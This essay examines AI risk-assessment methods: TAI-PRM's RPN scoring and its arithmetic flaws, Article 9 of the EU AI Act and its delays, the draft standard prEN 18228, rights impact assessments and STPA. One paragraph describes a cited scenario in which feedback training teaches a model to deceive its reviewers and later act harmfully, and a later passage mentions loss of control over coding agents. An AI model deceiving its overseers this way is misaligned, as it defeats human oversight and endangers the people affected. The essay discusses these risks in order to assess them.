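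### Testing the arithmetic

Oddly, the total can also fall when the team finds another failure. If the team had overlooked the robustness failure with an RPN of 25, the average for robustness would have been (80 + 50 + 75) / 3, or 68.3, and the component's total would have been 268.3. Including that failure lowered the total by almost 11 points.

Averaging can change the decision. Suppose the company uses the high-risk range, in which a total of 257.5 means "treat", and the team then finds two trivial transparency faults with an RPN of 1 each. The average for transparency falls from 150 to 75.5, and the total falls to 183, which means "tolerate". The component is slightly worse than the company thought, but the company no longer has to treat the risk. A team could therefore avoid the cost of treatment by listing trivial faults, which would also make its assessment look thorough.

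Equal weights make this worse, but proper weights wouldn't fully solve it. If the team could count failing conditions, it might give two trivial faults small weights, but these would still take some weight away from the serious ones because the weights have to add up to 1. The underlying problem is that an average describes a typical failure, but the company needs to know how much harm all the failures could do.

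Averaging also hides the worst result. The most serious failure the team found was a transparency failure with an RPN of 200, but the total would be the same if both transparency failures had scored 150. In a larger family, averaging can hide even a failure with the maximum score of 1,000. If the other nine failures in a family of ten each score 1, the average is about 101, which is tolerable even for a high-risk component.

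Adding up the families' scores creates the opposite problem. Three families can reach a total of 3,000, and all 11 can reach 11,000, but the ranges end at 1,000 because they are for a single RPN. Suppose a limited-risk component has one failure in each of five families, and each failure has an RPN of 100. The total is 500, so the company has to treat the component. Another component that has only one failure, with an RPN of 400, is tolerable.

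The result therefore depends a good deal on how the team groups the failures. These are the same seven RPNs, combined in different ways:

| Method | Result | Limited risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average over all seven | 82.9 | Tolerate | Tolerate |
| Highest RPN | 200 | Tolerate | Tolerate |
| Two families, with robustness and safety together | 206 | Tolerate | Treat |
| Three families, as in the example | 257.5 | Tolerate | Treat |
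| Sum of all seven | 580 | Treat | Treat |

The top row applies the GRPN formula to the whole component with equal weights. The definition of α arguably implies this approach, since it divides by all the failing conditions in the system. The grouping into two families is as reasonable as the example's, because the EU expert group treats technical robustness and safety as a single requirement. None of these choices depends on how dangerous the camera is.

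The ranges matter even more than the grouping. TAI-PRM also includes a method for setting them. The company lists all the RPNs that the three scales can produce and divides them into quarters. It tolerates risks in the lowest quarter, treats or transfers those in the middle half and terminates those in the highest quarter. Among the 1,000 possible combinations of scores, the lowest quarter ends at 42 and the highest begins at 240. By that rule, a total of 257.5 would mean "terminate". If the company applied the rule to each failure separately, it could tolerate only the one that scored 25 and would have to treat or transfer the other six. Even if it divided the scale from 0 to 1,000 into four equal parts, 257.5 would be slightly too high to tolerate.

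By comparison, the published ranges are very lenient. For a high-risk component, 71% of all possible score combinations are tolerable, and for a limited-risk component about 90% are. A failure therefore has to score badly on all three scales at once before anyone has to act. Companies wouldn't necessarily tolerate 90% of the failures they find, because real failures aren't spread evenly over the combinations.

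### Problems with multiplying scores

A company could avoid the problem with totals by judging each failure separately, but critics have long objected to the RPN itself. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* uses RPNs but questions whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful at all. It adds that the scores are subjective, since reliable data are often missing, and that the resulting numbers are unevenly distributed.

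Multiplying the scores is doubtful because they are ordinal, meaning they only rank things. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose that on a factory's occurrence scale, a 2 means once in ten years and a 4 means once a month. The second failure happens 120 times as often, but the higher score only doubles the RPN.

For the same reason, very different failures can get the same score. A rare failure that could kill somebody might score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, and a constant nuisance might score 2 × 10 × 4 = 80. A moderately annoying fault that scores 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 ranks above the potentially fatal one.

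The choice of scales also has a large effect. PTC's *Criticality Assessment Methods*, a manual for reliability software, explains that RPNs run from 1 to 1,000 on the ten-point scales common in the car industry, but up to 10,000 on the American military scales, where occurrence goes up to 100. The military scales therefore give likelihood far more weight, relative to severity and difficulty of detection, than the car industry's scales do. The user also has to set the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk.

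RPNs are unevenly distributed. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be the product of three scores from 1 to 10. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores, half give 105 or less, and only seven give more than 800. Those seven contain only nines and tens, with at least one ten. So if a high-risk component has a failure that is certain to happen (10), that would kill somebody (10), and that people are unlikely to notice in time (8), its RPN is 800, which is in the "treat" range, one point short of "terminate".

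The RPN formula works least well for rare disasters. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes one in advanced AI. Developers train a model with human feedback, but the training rewards answers that trick the reviewers, so the model learns to deceive them and later takes harmful actions to reach its goals. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero, and concludes that the criticality is extreme. On TAI-PRM's scales, such a failure might get a 10 for severity, a 2 for occurrence and a 10 for detection, since a deceptive model is very hard to catch. The resulting RPN of 200 is tolerable even in the high-risk tier, but most people would agree with the paper's conclusion instead.

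Another objection is that the RPN leaves out how often people are exposed to the hazard. Levinson (2017), in *Replacing the Risk Priority Number*, argues that a risk assessment should account for exposure explicitly. Suppose a camera misses one in every thousand workers who come near a robot. If ten people a day come near the robot, the camera misses someone about every 100 days. If the factory moves the robot next to the canteen and 5,000 people a day walk past, the camera misses about five a day. A team that bases its occurrence score on the camera's error rate would give the same score in both places. It could avoid this by scoring the number of people missed per year, but the scale's definition has to specify that measure.

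Errors of this kind do more damage when a computer uses the scores than when people do. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming (2025)*, which cites TAI-PRM for the concept of ethical risk, treats reducing such risks in medical AI as an optimisation problem, to be solved again in each phase of the system's life. This could help a hospital with many risks and a small budget. But an experienced engineer who sees a deadly fault scored at 80 and a nuisance at 90 will probably ignore the ranking, whereas an optimiser will use the scores as given unless somebody has built in a rule about severity.

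### Ways to repair the scoring

Quality engineers have known about these problems for years and have several ways to reduce their effects. The mildest is to use RPNs only for ranking. A team puts its failures in order, perhaps on a Pareto chart (a bar chart with the highest bar first), and works down the list without deciding whether an RPN of 200 is high. This avoids arbitrary cut-offs between "tolerate" and "treat", but it doesn't correct the order when a deadly fault ranks below a nuisance. It also gives a company no reason to stop using a component, since some failure is always at the top of the list, however serious or minor it is.

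Severity cut-offs deal with this better. CERM Academy's *Step 4 Risk Based Planning* (2014) recommends ranking by RPN but says a team must act on a severe failure even if its RPN is low. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, advises teams to start with severity scores of 9 and 10 unless a customer or company policy requires another method. With such a rule, the deceptive model and the rare deadly fault would both get attention regardless of their other scores.

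With a cut-off, whether an ethical hazard gets treated depends mostly on how its severity is scored. Engineers broadly agree that a death is a 10, but it is less clear whether secretly monitoring workers is a 4 or a 9. Before scoring, a company should therefore describe the upper end of the scale for each family of hazards, with examples, and preferably together with the people who would be harmed by the failure. Sceptics would add that some wrongs don't belong on such a scale.

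A team can also leave out detection and rank failures by severity and occurrence alone, as PTC's software allows. An alarm then no longer makes a failure look less serious, but failures also no longer rank higher for being hard to notice. That is a drawback for ethical hazards, since bias and misuse of data can go on for years before anyone finds out.

An action-priority table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of severity, occurrence and detection ratings, so the team doesn't have to multiply them. The American and German car industries adopted such a table in their joint FMEA handbook of 2019. Whoever fills in the table can still do it badly, but other people can read and dispute each cell. For instance, a works council could object to a cell that gives low priority to severe failures that happen once a year. The same decision would be much harder to notice if it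 followed from a formula and a limit of 200.

TAI-PRM already allows this. One version of its heat map, a grid of severity against likelihood, uses rules of the form "if the likelihood is p and the severity is c, then the risk is r", and the company assigns each result to one of the four Ts. A company could apply these rules to each failure and leave out the RPNs and totals, while keeping the tiers, the families and the catalogue. If managers want a summary of the whole component, the team could report the worst failure in each family, so that finding an extra minor fault could never improve the result. In the published example, that would be 80 for robustness, 200 for transparency and 50 for safety, or the corresponding priorities from a table.

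With a severity cut-off, the decision on disruptive traits would depend mainly on the team's severity score of 5. That score may be reasonable if the robot also has a pressure mat or moves too slowly to hurt anyone. If the camera is the only thing keeping the arm away from people, a 9 or a 10 would be easier to defend, and the company would have to treat the failure however rarely it happens.

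## The regulatory view: hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights

Under TAI-PRM, a company decides for itself whether secretly monitoring its workers rates a 4 or a 9 for severity. Supporters of rights-based regulation think companies should have much less say. In their view, legislators and courts have already decided which human interests deserve protection, and a hazard is anything in an AI system that could damage one of those interests. The developer still has to identify the hazards.

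The main argument for this view is that a fundamental right belongs to the person it protects, so a company has no business ranking it. A job applicant's right not to suffer discrimination, for example, belongs to the applicant. A company that follows Vyhmeister and colleagues screens for fundamental rights at the start, then ranks its other values and may drop some. Courts have also spent decades interpreting these rights, and people whose rights are violated have somewhere to complain. The duties also bind companies, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts them with the voluntary guidance that the United States has so far favoured, such as NIST's framework.

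Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the main difficulties of regulating AI by risk to the involvement of fundamental rights and the values of society. Someone has to interpret "dignity" or "non-discrimination" before anyone can estimate a risk to it, much as an engineer has to choose among competing measures of fairness. In addition, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mostly binds public authorities, and it affects companies largely through other laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment. A software company that tries to estimate its "risk to fundamental rights" may therefore find few court rulings about companies like itself.

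### How the expert group's guidelines became law

The European Commission drew on the expert group's seven requirements in a 2020 white paper and in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The final Act, published in July 2024, makes much of the content of these requirements binding, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Expert group's requirement | Duty in the AI Act | What the duty leaves out |
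|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Most of what autonomy means for people who don't operate the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for training and test data (Article 10) | Most of privacy, which data protection law covers |
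| Transparency | Instructions for the organisation that uses the system (Article 13) | Explanations for many people whom other AI systems affect |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias and correcting it (Article 10) | A say for the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost nothing | Energy use and benefits to society |
| Accountability | Documentation, logs and quality management (Articles 11, 12 and 17) | Compensation, which other laws govern |

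The rest is voluntary. The Act's preamble describes the expert group's requirements as non-binding principles that developers should apply when possible and that should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Companies can sign up to such codes under Article 95. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an amendment that would have required everyone who develops or uses AI to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, but the final text doesn't include it.

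Societal and environmental well-being is the only requirement that TAI-PRM applies even to minimal-risk components. It is also the only one that the Act leaves almost entirely voluntary, so a company that does only what the Act requires could ignore the electricity its model uses, unless another law covers it.

The Act also sorts systems by what people use them for. According to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*, nine practices are illegal outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. A company can't save such a system by showing that harm is unlikely. High-risk uses, which the Act allows under conditions, include marking exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. (Some sceptics object that this confuses being trustworthy with posing an acceptable risk.)

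### What Article 9 requires

If a company sells software that ranks job applications and a public hospital uses it to recruit nurses, the company is the provider under the Act and the hospital is the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is essentially Guide 51's definition.

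The provider has to take these steps, and repeat them for as long as the system is in use:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The software might rank women lower, for example, because it learned from a hospital that promoted mostly men.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A busy recruiter might treat the ranking as a decision and never open the applications at the bottom.
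3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data from the system's actual use.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks.

The measures must reduce the risk from each hazard, and the overall risk of the system, to a level judged acceptable. Their order of preference in *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, closely follows Guide 51's. Design comes first, as far as technically feasible, and the last step can include training for deployers as well as information.

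Other paragraphs require the provider to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them before selling it. This is stricter than TAI-PRM, which let the ASSISTANT team tolerate its camera's failures before measuring them. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

Fairness gets firmer treatment than in TAI-PRM too. Discrimination is always on the list for a high-risk system, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right.

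Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If every hospital in a region buys the same software, they may all overlook the same nurse. The provider can correct a bias in the software's ranking but can do little about its market share, so at least part of that risk falls outside the article.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 9 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. According to its preamble, standards were late and national authorities were set up late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The amendment did not change the text of Article 9.

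| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

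Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The vendor of the ranking software would therefore have a reason to start selling early, and it might hesitate to rebuild a biased model because a big enough repair would trigger all the new duties. The exemption is more limited for sales to public hospitals because of the 2030 deadline.

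The amendment matters even more for factories. Legislators moved machinery to the part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. Those requirements would apply to a camera that keeps a robot arm away from workers. Legislators called them health and safety requirements, so they should cover a camera that fails to detect women in headscarves, but it is less clear how far they will protect workers' privacy. Software that rates workers' performance is on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 9 itself will apply to it.

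Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Someone who mainly cares about the nurses would make nearly the opposite complaint, that the delay makes them wait until the end of 2027 or longer for protections that legislators agreed on in 2024.

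### The draft standard, prEN 18228

Article 9 contains no numbers and little method. A harmonised standard is supposed to supply the details, though companies don't have to use it. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the company complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Most companies will probably prefer that to proving compliance another way, so whoever writes the standard has a lot of influence over what Article 9 means in practice.

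In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, released a draft standard called *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228). It is mainly for providers and builds on the way companies already manage product safety. It sets out a process for finding hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimating and controlling the risks, and monitoring how well the controls work. Some of its vocabulary comes from the standard for medical devices. It places a "risk scenario" and a "hazardous situation" between a hazard and the harm. This should help with a hazard like biased training data in a hiring system, which harms nobody until a recruiter acts on the system's ranking.

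Providers have to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft doesn't specify any acceptable levels. It also excludes risks to the organisation itself, such as a lawsuit or bad publicity for the vendor of the ranking software.

The draft and the definition of an ethical risk from Vyhmeister and colleagues would often flag the same fault, but for different reasons:

| | E-risk | prEN 18228 |
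|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The AI system's ethical objectives, including values the company adds | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| How to measure it | Probability of an event and its impact on the objectives | Probability of harm and its severity |
| Damage to the environment | Counts in itself, if it is an objective | Counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights |
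| Who sets the limit | The company | The company, using objective criteria |

When e-risks are defined by a company's objectives, the company can shorten its list of e-risks by narrowing those objectives. A provider that follows the draft can't remove non-discrimination this way, but it doesn't have to consider whether its system benefits anyone, which a company could easily make an objective under the other definition.

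The factory has an e-risk simply because it has no policy for deleting footage of its workers. Under the draft, somebody has to identify a harm to the workers. This may not be hard, because the draft uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious injuries. If keeping the footage breaks data protection law, nobody has to show that the workers suffered any further harm.

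The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for the regulatory view. Its supporters object to companies choosing their own values, but under the draft companies still choose how much damage to those values is acceptable. Companies must support their choice with evidence and take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. This works reasonably well for bodily injury, since engineers can look up accident rates for comparable machines, but there is often no equivalent data for rights. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on standards, notes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking.

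Lawyers also approach the question differently from engineers. Under the Charter, an interference with a right can be lawful if it has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact, and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The legislators argued that their own ban on "nudification" apps, which restricts freedom of expression, passed this test because it was narrow and protected other people's rights. They didn't estimate how often the ban would stop someone from publishing a picture. The draft's annex on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights is informative, so a company can follow the standard without it.

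### Where the standard stands, and who objects

The draft has been through public consultation in at least some countries. The Greek standards body took comments until the end of June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The drafters still have to address the comments, so the text may change, and companies can't yet rely on it for a presumption that they comply.

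The standards for high-risk systems are also late. The European Parliament's research service reports in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Some of the disputes are about content. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the proposed Act and the draft request to the standards bodies both linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two relate. The drafters had to work that out themselves, and they seem to have become more cautious over time. According to an earlier description on DIN's project page *AI Risk Management*, the standard would cover effects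 on organisations, markets and society, and provide methods for reaching an acceptable level of risk. In February, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the trade union confederation ETUC reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. In the May version, the scope no longer mentions markets or society and doesn't specify acceptable levels.

A narrower scope is reasonable because a software vendor can't assess its effect on society very well, and a single limit would hardly suit both exam marking and surgery. But a narrower scope also leaves fewer people thinking about effects that build up across many companies, and Article 9 already excludes some of these effects.

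Other critics object to how the standards are made. The committee is supposed to include expertise on fundamental rights, but most of the experts in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw prohibitive barriers for civil society groups, including the time required, the opaque process and the dominance of industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened the inquiry *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission, but two days later published a request for better transparency, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

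This weakens the claim that regulation gets its values from a democratic process. Elected legislators chose to protect non-discrimination, but a committee that most citizens have never heard of is writing the procedure for deciding how much discrimination is too much, and a company will then use that procedure to set the limit.

### A scenario model with a proportionality test

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that the Act sorts systems into broad risk categories, largely by area of application, but lacks a clear method for assessing the risk in a concrete situation. They borrow one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats risk as dependent on circumstances as well as on a dangerous event. A flood, for example, does more damage in a crowded valley with poor housing and no warning system.

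Their model has four determinants of risk:

- Hazard: the source of possible harm.
- Exposure: the people, rights or other things that the hazard could reach.
- Vulnerability: how badly they would suffer if it did.
- Response: the measures already in place, which can reduce the risk or sometimes add to it.

Each determinant has its own drivers, which can strengthen or weaken one another. The analyst builds a scenario from them, estimates the risk, and then uses a proportionality test to weigh the competing values.

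The hospital's ranking software is a worked example, again with fictional figures. The hospital gets 2,000 applications a year, and recruiters read the 600 that the software ranks highest. The hazard is that the software marks down applicants with employment gaps, most of whom are women who took parental leave. The exposure is the 300 applicants a year who have such a gap. If the software treated them like everyone else, recruiters would read 30% of their applications, or 90. They read only 12%, or 36, so 54 people a year lose a fair chance.

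As a response, the hospital already has recruiters read a random quarter of the low-ranked applications, which cuts the number of applicants who lose their chance from 54 to about 40. Vulnerability depends on the town. If this is the only hospital for 100 kilometres, a nurse it overlooks may have to move or leave the profession. The same mistake does far less harm in a city with ten hospitals that recruit in different ways. The Act classifies the software as high-risk in both places.

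Now suppose the hospital can remove the dates of employment from applications before the software sees them, which would reduce the 40 to about 7. Or it could stop using the software and have recruiters read the remaining 1,050 applications. At ten minutes each, this would take 175 hours a year and nobody would lose their chance because of the ranking. A proportionality test has three parts:

1. Suitability: does the measure serve its purpose? Both do.
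2. Necessity: would something less burdensome work equally well? Removing the dates is less burdensome than giving up the software, but it doesn't work equally well, because 7 people still lose out. So giving up the software passes.
3. Balance: is the gain worth the burden? Here the hospital has to compare a fair chance for 7 more people with 175 hours of work.

The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has a formula for the last part. In its simplest version, someone rates the gain and the burden as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), then divides the gain by the burden. Suppose the hospital is short of staff, so the burden is moderate. If the loss to the 7 applicants is serious, the result is 4 / 2 = 2, and the hospital should give up the software. If the loss is light because there are few of them, the result is 1 / 2 = 0.5, and removing the dates is enough.

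This has much the same weakness as TAI-PRM's severity scores, because one debatable rating decides the outcome. The model's advantage is in the earlier steps. An FMEA of the software would probably find the employment gaps, but the formula S × O × D wouldn't prompt a team to ask how many other hospitals there are. The drawback is the work involved, since a vendor with 500 customers can't write a scenario for every town, and the customers know their own towns much better.

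### Assessing the impact on rights

Article 27 gives some customers that job. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The hospital would have to do one for its ranking software, covering:

- how it will use the software in recruitment
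- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the software could affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the software
- what the hospital will do if the harm occurs, including how applicants can complain

A supermarket chain that recruits with the same software wouldn't have to do an assessment, although its applicants face the same hazard.

The duty starts on 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for it, written with input from the EU's rights agency. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, the hospital will have to use it and send the results to the national market surveillance authority.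 Since the July amendment, the hospital can also reuse relevant parts of the assessment that data protection law requires. That assessment is unlikely to include much about nurses who took parental leave, so the hospital can't rely on it alone.

A questionnaire makes the hospital look at its own applicants, which Article 9 can't make a distant vendor do. But the hospital can go ahead without getting anyone's approval or consulting the applicants.

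HUDERIA, a method from the Council of Europe, takes consultation more seriously. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 to support the organisation's treaty on AI, and using it is voluntary. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has four parts:

1. Context-based risk analysis. The assessors look for risk factors in the system's purpose, its design and the place where people will use it, and decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile.
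2. Stakeholder engagement. They work out who could suffer, including people with little power, and bring them in.
3. Risk and impact assessment. They judge each possible harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects), whether anyone can reverse it, and how probable it is.
4. Mitigation plan. They try to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and finally to compensate them.

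The assessors repeat the assessment when the system or its setting changes. Reversibility is a useful addition to the scales in TAI-PRM, where a wrong that can be corrected may get the same severity score as a permanent one. For example, the hospital could invite an overlooked nurse to the next round of interviews, but not if she has already moved away. Applicants who talked to the assessors might mention parental leave before the software had rejected anyone. Early screening also matters, because few organisations could afford a full assessment of low-stakes software, such as a program that suggests canteen menus.

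### How much risk reduction is enough?

None of these methods determines how much a provider must reduce risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and to ensure that "any" remaining risk was acceptable. The Parliament wanted to add a reasonableness standard. The final text requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and only the "relevant" remaining risk has to be acceptable.

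Suppose the vendor of the ranking software has removed the dates, but 7 applicants a year at this hospital still lose a fair chance. Better training data would cost €20,000 and reduce the number to 5. A new model would cost €2 million and reduce it to 4. The vendor has to pay for both if it must reduce the risk as far as possible, but it can probably stop after the training data if it only has to do what is reasonable.

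The best argument for "as far as possible" is that the vendor gets the savings while somebody else bears the risk. The vendor also estimates the new model's cost and benefit, and it has an incentive to overstate the cost and understate the benefit. A strict duty takes those estimates out of the decision. It also fits the idea of a right, since the fifth nurse is just as entitled to fair treatment even if helping her is expensive. A version of this duty already works in EU law, which requires makers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

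*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* argues for a reasonableness standard. It calls the Commission's approach unworkable and recommends that companies and regulators consider costs and benefits when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Almost any system could be slightly safer, so a literal duty to do everything possible has no clear stopping point. A small company might give up on a useful product, and a large one might ignore the duty because nobody could meet it. The vendor might also prevent far more unfairness by spending the €2 million on a different fault. Courts have long experience of judging what is reasonable, and they can examine the reasons a company is required to give.

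British safety law has long used a rule that falls between these positions. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and since a 1949 judgment they can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the European Commission's challenge to Britain's use of this standard in 2007. Under such a rule, the vendor would clearly have to buy the training data. It could probably refuse the new model, but would have to justify the refusal with figures.

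That seems the better rule for the ranking software, provided that someone other than the vendor can check the figures. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* also supports more stakeholder involvement and more guidance from regulators. Article 9 as adopted doesn't require providers to consult anyone, and without outside scrutiny a vendor could treat only the measures it had already budgeted for as "reasonable".

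The final wording can support either side. A new model is technically feasible at €2 million, and the article doesn't mention cost. But the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and a vendor could argue that spending €2 million to help one applicant a year isn't reasonable. The draft standard wouldn't settle the dispute, because it lets the vendor set the acceptable number of overlooked nurses.

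## Two alternatives from safety engineering: starting from losses and arguing the ethical case

A company that follows TAI-PRM or Article 9 looks for things that could go wrong and then decides how much of each risk to accept. Some safety engineers object to searching part by part, because harm often comes from interactions between parts that each work correctly. Others object to deciding risk by risk, because a system whose risks are all tolerable can still be unfair to the people who bear them.

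### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on an accident model that engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Older methods such as FMEA treat an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors. This approach works less well for software, which can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations. In her model, accidents happen when nothing in that system keeps it within safe limits.

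The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose the losses to prevent. A loss is damage to something that stakeholders value, such as a patient's life or privacy. Analysts then set the boundary of the system and list its hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers can be people, teams or programs. They send control actions to the things they control and get feedback in return. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls.
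3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are the ones that could lead to a hazard.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which are the reasons why a controller might take an unsafe action or fail to take a necessary one.

Suppose the hazard in the X-ray example is that an urgent X-ray waits unread. A radiologist can prevent this by moving the X-ray to the front of the queue. That control action can be unsafe in four ways:

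- Nobody takes it: the radiologist leaves an urgent X-ray near the bottom, where the model put it.
- Somebody takes it wrongly: the radiologist moves up a routine X-ray, which pushes an urgent one back.
- It comes at the wrong time: the radiologist moves the X-ray only at the end of the shift.
- It lasts too long or not long enough: the queue software restores the model's order within the hour.

In the fourth step, analysts ask why the radiologist might leave the X-ray at the bottom. In the hospital's monthly tests, radiologists found fewer and fewer of the urgent X-rays there, although no component was at fault. An STPA team would look at the feedback radiologists get. Nobody tells them when the model was wrong, so they see little reason to keep checking. The hospital could therefore require that radiologists see every urgent case they missed.

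Analysts don't estimate probabilities in any of these steps. They only ask whether an action could lead to a hazard, and whether the hazard could lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. Many of the problems they find are features of the design, such as the hospital not telling radiologists about missed cases, and a failure rate would mean little for these.

New systems also have no record from which to calculate a rate. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered estimating how likely an AI company is to lose control of the agents that write its code. They decided against it because there is no established way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still immature. They also rejected FMEA because it is less suited to risks that arise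 from how components interact.

STPA gives a company little help in setting priorities. Two unsafe actions that could each kill a patient look equally urgent, even if one happens every night and the other once in ten years. A team can start with the most serious losses, but after that it needs estimates from another source of how often each action happens.

### PHASE: three case studies

Most guidance on STPA is for systems such as nuclear power plants. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it to AI and to harms such as discrimination. Its guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), draws partly on what practitioners said about FMEA and STPA. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but adds social losses, such as loss of privacy or justice, to the usual injuries and poor performance. Analysts also draw the boundary around a process, such as preparing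 the data, rather than around the model, because developers have much more control over how they prepare data than over what a model learns from it.

The three researchers applied STPA to three systems and looked at three stages of each, such as data preparation, model development and use.

| | Sepsis alarm | Insulin dosing | Storyboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn doctors early of infections in premature babies | Set insulin doses for people with diabetes | Generate pictures that help filmmakers plan a video |
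| Type of AI | Linear regression | Reinforcement learning | Text-to-image models |
| Who decides | The doctor | The software | The filmmaker |
| Some of the losses | Life, time, privacy | Life, quality of life, money | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |
| Unsafe control actions | 33 in three stages | 17 in the device alone | 47 in three stages |

The counts don't show which system is most dangerous, because they depend on how many control actions the analyst chose to examine.

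When Rismani and colleagues studied the sepsis alarm, it was running in the background at a Dutch hospital, but doctors weren't using it yet. Their analysis of its future use required two diagrams. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it only gives them feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctors, even if everyone still calls it decision support. A list of component faults could be the same in both cases, even though the second arrangement takes a decision away from the doctor, who will probably still be blamed for a mistake.

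The analysis also revealed a hazard in the data. Some entries in a baby's records may be there only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that learned from those entries could do very well in tests and still give little early warning.

The insulin system reads a glucose sensor and sets doses automatically. All 17 unsafe control actions in the device amounted to giving too much or too little insulin, and none directly concerned a social or ethical risk, although the losses included the patient's autonomy. The analysts found an ethical hazard when they moved the boundary of the analysis to the design of the software. Its developers might train it in a simulation that leaves out data from underrepresented groups, and those patients would then get the wrong doses. An analyst who had stopped at the device would have missed this hazard, so starting from losses isn't enough by itself.

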